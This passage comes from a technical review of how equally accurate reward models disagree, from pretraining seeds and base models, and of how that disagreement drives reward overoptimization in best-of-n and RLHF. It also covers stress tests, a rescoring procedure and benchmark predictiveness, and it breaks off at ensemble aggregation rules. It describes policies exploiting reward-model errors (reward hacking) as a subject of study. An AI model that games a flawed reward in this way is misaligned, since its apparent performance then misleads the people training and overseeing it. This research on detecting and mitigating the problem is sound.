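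Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to distribution shift, but the fractions are nearly constant, so best-of-n seems to add little to it. Much of the shift may exist before any selection. In Helpfulness, for example, a 52-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses that raters compared, while a small version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the best-of-n candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty doesn't address this kind of shift, because it measures distance from the starting policy, not from the preference data.

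The straight-line calculation can also fail if some scores are much less certain than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three answers in which the worst answer had a very uncertain score. They drew the three scores 1,000 times and optimized a policy on each draw. In 39% of draws, the policy did worse than choosing at random. Optimization tends to pick responses with uncertain scores because a large positive error can rank them first, while a large negative error only rules them out.

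### Reinforcement learning

Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy writes. Responses that the starting policy almost never produced can become common under RLHF, which moved the policy much further from its start than best-of-n did in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The relation between two reward models' scores may be different for those responses.

If scores were jointly normal, the exact RLHF solution would raise A's average by its variance divided by λ, and B's average by k times as much, while leaving the variances and the correlation unchanged. A weaker penalty would then widen the gap between the averages, as a larger n does, without making the models rank responses less consistently.

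While training policies on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each post in a validation set every 2,000 steps. They calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models, which measures how similarly two models order the five summaries. The correlation fell during training, most strongly when λ was low, and it was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs. Having more candidates can explain the fall in top-choice agreement, but it can't explain this decline, because the number of summaries was always five.

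A lower correlation still doesn't prove that the reward models' errors grew. If training makes all of a policy's summaries good in the ways that both models reward, the remaining differences in their scores will be mostly errors. Suppose that the models initially share 76% of their variance, which gives a correlation of 0.76. If the shared variance falls to a quarter and the model-specific variance stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.44. The driving model now ranks the policy's summaries less reliably, although its errors are no larger.

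Scores from an additional model show that something worse than this can happen. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, which had 79.5% accuracy on TL;DR. These are its average scores for summarization policies, each trained against a single reward model:

| KL penalty λ | Driving model with 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
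| 0.5 | −0.966 | −0.791 | −0.736 |
| 0.3 | −0.783 | −0.387 | −0.299 |
| 0.1 | −0.397 | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| 0.03 | −0.458 | 1.511 | 1.590 |
| 0.01 | −1.784 | 1.429 | 1.728 |

With the strongest penalty, the size of the driving model makes little difference. With the weakest, policies trained against the smallest and largest models differ by 3.5 points. The smallest models produced the clearest overoptimization. Weakening their penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the T5-XXL score by 1.4 points, to below that of the most tightly constrained policy. A constant positive k can't produce this drop, because every increase in the driving model's score would then raise the T5-XXL score too. The three sizes also differ in accuracy by a few percentage points, so the table doesn't compare equally accurate reward models, but it does show how much a weak penalty can magnify a difference of that size.

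The pattern on Helpfulness was similar. For policies trained against the smallest reward models, the T5-XXL score fell from 1.432 at λ = 0.1 to −0.349 at λ = 0.025. Even for policies trained against the largest, it fell from 2.321 at λ = 0.025 to 2.245 at λ = 0.01.

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the driving models, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also asked PaLM 2 Large, which had not been trained on those data, to compare each policy's responses with the starting policy's. To limit the effect of order, they showed it each pair in both orders and took a majority vote over 16 answers. They tested only policies trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization in RLHF than T5-XXL's had, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence increased. Disagreement between reward models trained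 on the same data may therefore understate how much the driving model overrates a policy.

We can't easily tell whether RLHF is inherently more prone to divergence than best-of-n, because KL divergence isn't a good scale for comparing them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and that it also overoptimized at a higher KL. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning had a higher peak gold score. An RLHF policy at 20 nats therefore hasn't necessarily been optimized more than a best-of-n policy at 5 nats.

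The two groups also varied the KL penalty in different ways. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, but warned that this might depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of λ for a fixed number of steps, roughly to convergence. They argued that a policy partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Their results therefore come closer to showing the optimal policy for each reward model at a given penalty.

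### More recent reward models

Public reward models can disagree much more than the T5 models did. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, generated ten responses to each of 300 prompts with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and ranked them with three public reward models. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of Bai and colleagues. They reported how two of the reward models compared with the third, UltraRM-13B:

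| Compared with UltraRM-13B | Pairs of responses ranked in opposite orders | Same top response |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 10% |

For comparison, the 3-billion-parameter T5 models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 19% of Helpfulness pairs, and they agreed on the top response 54% of the time with 8 candidates and 44% with 16. If the public models' scores were jointly normal, their disagreement rates would imply correlations of about 0.56 and 0.30. Choosing the best of n responses by one model's score would then raise the other model's score by only about 56% or 30% as much, with each gain measured in that model's own standard deviations.

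This comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from underspecification, because the models were trained on different preference datasets, as Wang and colleagues note, and also differ in base model and size. Two models trained on different raters' choices could disagree even if each correctly predicted its own raters' choices. The ten responses also came from Qwen3-8B before any optimization, so the figures measure the starting level of disagreement.

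Wang and colleagues also observed overoptimization with current models. They used a reward model to guide Qwen3-8B's choice of each token. As they gave the reward more weight, the average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as unguided ones fell below 40%. Only one reward model guided the responses, so the experiment shows that the reward diverged from GPT-4's ratings, but not that an equally accurate reward model would have scored the responses differently.

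No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full design of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used several pretraining runs and several reward-training seeds and compared all the resulting models on optimized outputs, perhaps because pretraining a modern language model several times just to vary its seed would take so much compute. Repeating only the reward training takes much less, and Banerjee and colleagues did this with ten reward models built on Google's Gemma 2B. However, they trained policies on the average of the ten scores, so they did not measure how differently the individual models would score a policy optimized against one of them.

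Their results do point to another source of variation, which is randomness in policy training and evaluation. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies separately by standard PPO against that average, and a reward model based on Llama 3 8B rated 29% of them worse than the starting policy. Because all 80 were trained against the same score, the differences between them must come from this randomness. An experiment that trained one policy per reward model and compared the finished policies would mix this randomness with the differences between the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem in their rank correlations by having all the reward models score the same policy's outputs.

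## How much of the difference comes from pretraining?

In the T5 experiments, pretraining accounts for roughly 40% to 70% of the variation between reward models across both preference tasks and all three model sizes, with the lowest shares in the largest models. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed and the reward-training seed separately, so we can estimate each effect by treating a score as the sum of three independent parts: one that all 25 models share, one that depends on the pretraining run, and one that depends on the reward-training seed. For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models at n = 64, models from other pretraining runs showed 76% of the driving model's gain, and models from the same run showed 89%. By the straight-line calculation, the shared part makes up 76% of the variance in scores, pretraining adds 13% and reward training adds 11%. Pretraining therefore accounts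 for slightly more than half of the variation between these models.

The estimate combines the effects of the initial weights and the web text, since the pretraining seed changed both. It may also be too low for reward models in general, because the T5 models all had the same design and were trained on text from the same collection, while public base models from different companies differ in both.

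### How the starting model fills in missing scores

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear head. The score is then w · h(x, y), as in the linear analysis, where w is the head's weight vector and h(x, y) is the hidden representation produced by the rest of the network.

Suppose that training starts from w = 0 and changes only w. Each step of gradient descent on a comparison adds a positive multiple of h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the representations of the preferred and the rejected response. After training, the score of any response y is therefore

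r(x, y) = the sum over comparisons i of aᵢ · (hᵢ⁺ · h(x, y) − hᵢ⁻ · h(x, y))

where every aᵢ is positive. A response scores well if its representation is more similar to those of preferred responses than to those of rejected ones. The raters decide which response in each pair is the preferred one, but the similarities come from the language model.

Suppose the training data is a single comparison, in which a rater preferred a warm reply to a curt one, and a = 1. In one language model, the representation of "Love" has a product of 3 with the warm reply and 1 with the curt one, so "Love" scores 3 − 1 = 2. The products for "Freedom" are 2 and 1, so it scores 1. In a second language model, the products are 2 and 1.5 for "Love", which scores 0.5, and 3 and 1.5 for "Freedom", which scores 1.5. Both reward models order the training pair correctly, but they rank "Love" and "Freedom", which no rater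 compared, in opposite orders.

Developers usually adjust the rest of the network as well, though often only slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. If the changes are small, a similar formula holds approximately, with h replaced by a longer list of how sensitive the score is to each trainable weight. That list also depends mainly on the starting model. The formula explains how a base model could determine scores that the comparisons leave open, but nobody has traced this process inside a real reward model. Christian and colleagues suggest it for future work on the internal workings of networks.

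These scores also depend on how the reward is calculated from the starting model. A developer can add a linear head to the language model or calculate the reward from the probabilities the model gives to a response. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same language model, data and training objective. The version without a head tended to generalize worse, especially to unfamiliar responses, because it relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens.

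The error formula for linear reward models, v′S⁻¹v / N, takes the features as given, so it leaves out uncertainty about the representation. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that methods that optimize against the worst case within this kind of uncertainty range also ignore the uncertainty in the pretrained representations. Reward models built on two different base models can each have a small standard error and still disagree by much more than that.

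### Scoring every one-word answer

Scores that no rater has directly influenced are hard to examine one at a time. In 2025, Christian and colleagues addressed this problem with exhaustive token search, which produced the "Love" and "Freedom" results. The method ranks every possible one-token answer, so it doesn't depend on which answers a policy writes. The vocabulary includes emoji, pieces of words and fragments of code, few of which would appear as answers in preference data. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so a complete search isn't practical beyond one token.

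The "Love" and "Freedom" models also differed at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggested that the first pattern reflected training for harmlessness and the second reflected training for helpfulness. But the two models learned from the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers proposed that this happens because such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. If so, the failure is structural, and a different base model would not necessarily fix it.

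To measure the influence of the base model, they calculated Kendall's τ for each pair of the ten reward models. This is the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then tested whether τ was higher for models with the same base, the same developer, a similar size or a similar rank on RewardBench. The base model alone explained 27% of the variance in τ, according to the group's 2026 paper. But when they entered all four factors together, similarity in rank accounted for almost all of the effect of the other three. Their best-fitting regression explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model.

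Ten models are too few to separate the effects of base model, size and quality. The three highest-ranked models all used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the next six all used versions of Llama 3 with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The 27% figure may therefore include effects of size and quality.

### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues looked for a consistent direction in the differences. They used a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friendship" and "family". They used the same ten reward models to rank these words on 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "ever" and "in the world".

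On the positive prompts, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. A general preference for agency words wouldn't explain this reversal, because it would raise their scores on every prompt. The two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the values in each group were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

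That difference is moderate, but it was clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for optimization. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

A second dictionary, covering five moral values, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher both as the best thing and as the worst, so the difference may reflect how the models score certain words rather than what they treat as good.

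The same split between agency and communion exists in the language models themselves. The researchers took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to them as answers. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this pattern, so the difference existed before instruction training.

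They also compared the language models without choosing words in advance. Rearranging the exact RLHF solution shows that any language model π₂ can be treated as the result of optimizing another model π₁ against the reward

r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + C(x)

where C(x) is a prompt offset. Used directly, this formula gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever write, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. The researchers therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

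score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. A token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 scores 0.35. A token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ scores almost zero, although one probability is 10,000 times the other. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority. With a matching prompt format, those words had the ten highest scores.

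Among the 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share, "Freedom" had the highest score for the "greatest thing ever" prompt and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size. Against Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.89 for the smallest Gemma model, 1.45 for the middle one and 1.94 for the largest. But larger models may concentrate more of their probability on one answer, which would also widen the gap, so this result doesn't show that reward models built on larger language models differ more.

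### Training on identical comparisons

The ten public reward models differed in training data and methods as well as in base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both, including two passes through the data with LoRA. The comparisons came from either Skywork (about 77,000) or subsets of the larger Unified Feedback collection (13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000). They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search with the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

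In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then stayed about the same until training ended after 9,578 steps. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered that of communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". The preference comparisons therefore contained some information about these words, even though few raters can have compared them directly.

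With 16 comparisons per step, one pass through the Skywork data takes about 4,800 steps. The gap therefore stopped narrowing before the end of the first pass, and showing the models the same comparisons again did little to narrow it further. By step 4,000, the Llama-based model already ranked about 88% of token pairs in their final order, and the Gemma-based model about 92%.

New comparisons helped more. Runs with more data ended training with a smaller gap, and the data source made little difference. The researchers concluded that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The T5 reward models for Helpfulness learned from about 22,000, half of a 44,000-example dataset.

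The 100,000 figure doesn't apply to every base model. In an exploratory test with Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, the gap to the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. Differences between the Qwen-based models and the other two remained even in the largest runs.

Training on a large dataset doesn't guarantee that reward models with different bases will agree. The Generalizable Reward Models, a public family that includes the "Love" and "Freedom" models, were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, yet a large gap remained between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions. Their training kept the layer that predicts the next token and added a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text. That penalty may also preserve the base model's preferences, so ordinary training might close the gap with the same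 amount of data.

All these runs used fixed random seeds and weren't repeated, so we can't tell how much the gap varies between seeds or whether small differences between the data sizes are meaningful. The longer runs also had more training steps, although the second pass through the Skywork data suggests that extra steps alone wouldn't close the gap.

### Beyond one-word answers

People seldom ask a language model to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Christian and colleagues studied only two dimensions of value in their training runs, and they didn't train a policy against any of the reward models. A small difference in score could still have a large effect on a policy. In the 2025 search, the Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.359 points and its highest-scoring form of "love" 3.250. With λ = 0.1, the exact RLHF solution would multiply the odds of "freedom" over "love" by about 3.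 A policy that also started from Llama might already favour "freedom", and the KL penalty would then help preserve that preference.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested longer answers by having the ten models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts, many with names of several words. The average τ between two models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first, so reward models with closely related bases can still differ considerably. The team also used an optimization method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but they ran the two- and three-token searches only on the small Gemma-based model, so those searches couldn't test the difference between families.

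*RewardBench 2* includes an experiment in which reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a set of models derived from Llama) scored ordinary responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Because different reward models use different scales, the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

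Every reward model in this comparison ranked the same eight responses, so differences in response quality can't explain why the rankings differed. The comparison doesn't show which reward models were right. Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included responses from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on Skywork data did.

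The benchmark results also show how a starting model can change what a reward model is good at. The researchers trained reward models on the same combination of Tulu and Skywork data, using different starting models, and reported the best run for each. These are some of their accuracy scores, in percent, with the average covering all six parts of the benchmark:

| Starting model | Average | Factuality | Math | Safety |
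|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised training only | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The last two reward models have nearly the same average, but the Qwen-based one is about 10 points better on math and the Llama-based one about 10 points better on safety. Training after pretraining also matters, since the models in the first, second and fourth rows all start from the same pretrained Llama model but their averages differ by up to 8 points.

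### Families, seeds and scale

We can't use results for model families to estimate how large the differences between seeds are. Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture, vocabulary and later training. Two T5 runs differed only in the seed, so there is no reason to expect that one would predictably favour agency and the other communion. The family experiments are better evidence that preferences from pretraining can survive reward training, while the T5 experiments are more useful for judging how much reward models can vary when their developers change nothing deliberately.

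Larger models didn't remove the problem in either set of experiments. The gap between T5 reward models from different pretraining runs didn't close as the models got larger, and the public reward models that differed on agency and communion had up to 27 billion parameters. Both findings concern particular model families, and Christian and colleagues leave a general scaling law for future work.

More comparisons can reduce the influence of the starting model, but only for features that differ within the compared pairs. The linear analysis implies that far more comparisons are needed when those differences are small. The effect of the 100,000 comparisons in the Llama and Gemma experiment therefore depends on how often and how strongly those datasets contrasted agency with communion.

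## Can the problem be seen before a policy is trained?

Held-out accuracy can't reveal underspecification, because it measures only average performance on data like the training data, where the competing models are tied. The average can also hide differences within the test data. Suppose 40 of 2,000 held-out pairs involve verse, and one reward model orders 90% of them correctly and another 50%. If the two do equally well on everything else, their overall accuracies differ by only 0.8 points. That equals the standard deviation between the largest T5 summarization models, and is less than the standard error of about one point for an accuracy measured on 2,000 pairs.

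### Stress tests for reward models

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and each has a version for reward models. A stratified evaluation splits the test set by some feature and measures performance separately in each group. For a reward model, the groups could be topics, languages or ranges of response length. In the verse example, testing the 40 pairs separately would be enough to tell the two models apart. *RewardBench 2* reports accuracy by domain, which revealed the difference between the Llama-based and Qwen-based models on math and safety despite nearly equal averages.

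A shifted evaluation uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers could collect new preference labels for responses from a stronger language model, or from a policy that someone has already optimized. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained five reward models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, replacing the compared responses for some of the prompts with responses from the policy they planned to optimize. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the labels. They then measured accuracy, in percent, on both kinds of response:

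| Prompts with the policy's own responses in training | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| 25% | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 65.6 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 66.0 |

The models in the first three rows are within a point of each other on UltraFeedback but more than five points apart on the policy's responses. Models that did well on UltraFeedback and poorly on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking. The five models were trained on different data, so the table shows what a shifted evaluation can detect, not how much models differ when only the seed changes.

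A contrastive evaluation changes one feature of an input and checks how the output changes. A tester might give a reward model an answer and a longer version of the same answer, or the same content as prose and as a bulleted list. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels in the difference between their scores. If the score is 2c + w·f, as in the formatting example, raising f by one while holding c fixed changes the score by w, the weight that the comparisons did not determine. The test needs no rater if the edit clearly leaves quality unchanged. However, it is hard to change only one feature. Padding an answer makes it longer but also more tedious, so a lower score may be correct.

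*RewardBench 2* has a related test called Ties, with 102 questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that scored "green" two points above "red" would pass an ordinary accuracy test but would push an RLHF policy strongly towards green.

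In all these tests, underspecification shows up as variation between seeds, not as a low average. Suppose ten reward models with 71% held-out accuracy all score about 60% on responses from a stronger language model. They may share a weakness, or the new pairs may be harder to judge. If they instead range from 48% to 72%, the seed is determining how well they handle the new responses. Some spread is due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about two points with 500 test pairs. To indicate underspecification, the spread should be clearly wider than that, and wider than the same models' spread on an equally large held-out set.

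### Rescoring the selected responses

Most stress tests require new labels or careful editing. Comparing reward models with each other requires neither, and the best-of-n experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a procedure that developers can follow before they train a policy:

1. Train several reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds, using different pretrained models if possible, and confirm that their held-out accuracies match.
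2. Sample 16 responses from the starting policy to each of 500 prompts, and score them all with every reward model.
3. For each prompt and each reward model, subtract the model's average score for the 16 responses. This removes the prompt offset. Then divide by the typical standard deviation of that model's scores within a prompt.
4. Let each reward model in turn select its favourite response to each prompt, and compare its gain with the gains that the other models give the same selections.
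5. Compare the models' rankings of the 16 responses, one prompt at a time.

With five reward models, this takes 40,000 scores and no human judgments. The ratio of the gains estimates the slope k in the straight-line calculation. For the T5 models, that ratio hardly changed between n = 2 and n = 64, so measuring it at a small n can give a reasonable forecast for a larger n.

Using only one pretrained model would make the forecast too optimistic. With the largest T5 summarization models, a developer who varied only the reward-training seed would have seen less than half of the shortfall that appeared between pretraining runs. The procedure is also a better guide to best-of-n than to RLHF, because the starting policy writes all the responses. Adding responses from a policy optimized against another reward model would bring the test closer to RLHF, though the new policy may learn to write different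 responses.

### Agreement within a prompt

It might seem simpler to pool the scores for all the prompts and calculate one correlation between two models. The result can mislead, because it mixes agreement about responses with agreement about prompts. For each scorer, let B be the share of its variance that comes from differences between prompt averages, and let W = 1 − B be the share within prompts. Then

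pooled correlation = √(B₁B₂) · r_between + √(W₁W₂) · r_within

where r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages and r_within is the correlation after subtracting those averages. Only r_within affects the choice among responses to one prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores released with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best response would have given. It picked the best response 31.6% of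 the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the formula, agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.06 to the pooled correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

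Pooling is even less suitable for reward models trained on comparisons, because their prompt offsets are arbitrary. Suppose offsets account for 80% of the variance in each of two models' scores. Their pooled correlation is 0.2 if they rank every set of responses identically but have unrelated offsets, and 0.8 if they have the same offsets but unrelated rankings. Pooled correlation would therefore be much lower for two models that always choose the same response in best-of-n than for two models whose choices are unrelated.

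GPT-5 performed poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Most reward models wouldn't have this problem. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, it achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1% with separate scores. But in a small test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair worked less well than scoring each response separately.

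The gap between the two correlations wasn't specific to GPT-5. Five other language models judged responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
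| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns are close, as the straight-line calculation predicts. If the reference score rises linearly, on average, with the judge's score, best-of-n achieves a share of the possible improvement roughly equal to the within-prompt correlation. The two values were far apart in a pilot with 24 prompts and four responses from a single language model, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but the share was only 2.2%.

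The choice of candidate responses also affects the correlation. Landesberg had collected one deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including these raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four. Two reward models would probably also look more alike if the test included responses that any reward model would reject, which is a good reason to use the policy's own responses.

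### Does benchmark accuracy predict the outcome?

Using a public benchmark takes much less work than training several reward models, so developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this practice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how much gold reward a policy gained when optimized against a proxy, relative to the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

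A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies, and only some led to overoptimization. Testing the proxies on responses from the policy's own starting model didn't clearly improve the predictions. Of the four language models Wen and colleagues tried as sources of test responses, the starting model gave the best predictions for PPO but the worst for best-of-n. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

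Later results for best-of-n are more encouraging. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from a Tulu model on seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on those tests. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful for separating good reward models from bad ones, but less useful for choosing among equally accurate ones. At that correlation, the downstream performance of reward models with the same benchmark score would still have about half the standard deviation of the whole group.

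The same benchmark predicted RLHF results only roughly, at best. The researchers trained Tulu policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Scores above about 50 brought little further improvement, with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 producing similarly good policies. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline from overoptimization.

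Matching the reward model to the policy mattered more. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama. It also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's comparisons while PPO used Tulu's prompts, though changing the starting model had a stronger effect. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores therefore produced poor policies. The researchers recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model. They didn't establish why the mismatch does so much harm.

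*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives one reason why accuracy predicts RLHF results poorly. During RLHF, the policy becomes more likely to write responses that score above its current average, and the size of the change depends on how far above average they score. If all the responses the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, it learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores within a prompt under the starting policy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

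To test this, the researchers compressed the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Because ArmoRM was also the gold standard, the resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with V and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to including this artificial model. The average of V and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94, though the experiment involved only a handful of reward models.

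High variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but not in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate. The ranking of the four also changed with the starting policy. After putting the reward models on a common scale, developers can measure V before training, using the 16 responses per prompt from the rescoring procedure.

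In the largest recent comparison, accuracy appeared to be an even weaker predictor of RLHF results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for every policy and negative in some settings. They also tried a measure that ignores a ranking error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less likely. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

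### Errors that the tests miss

Stress tests cover only the features and shifts that someone thought to test. Exhaustive token search avoids this limitation for one-word answers but isn't practical for longer ones. A fixed test set is also unlikely to contain the responses that a particular reward model overrates most, because those responses may not exist until a policy is optimized against that model.

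Rescoring can uncover unexpected problems because nobody has to specify a feature in advance, but it detects only errors on which the reward models differ. Shared errors can be common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models in a panel were wrong on 51 test items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Comparing the models would not have revealed the error on any item where all nine gave the same wrong answer.

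## How much do ensembles of reward models help?

Identically trained reward models make partly different errors, so a developer can combine several of them into an ensemble and optimize the policy against the combined score. A response that exploits one member gains much less, because the other members score it lower. This works only to the extent that the members' errors are independent, since the ensemble still overrates any response that every member overrates.

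### Aggregation rules

Let r₁, …, rₘ be the scores that m members give to one response. An aggregation rule turns them into a single score. The common rules are:

- Mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m
- Median: the middle score when the scores are put in order
- Minimum, or worst-case optimization: min(r₁, …, rₘ)
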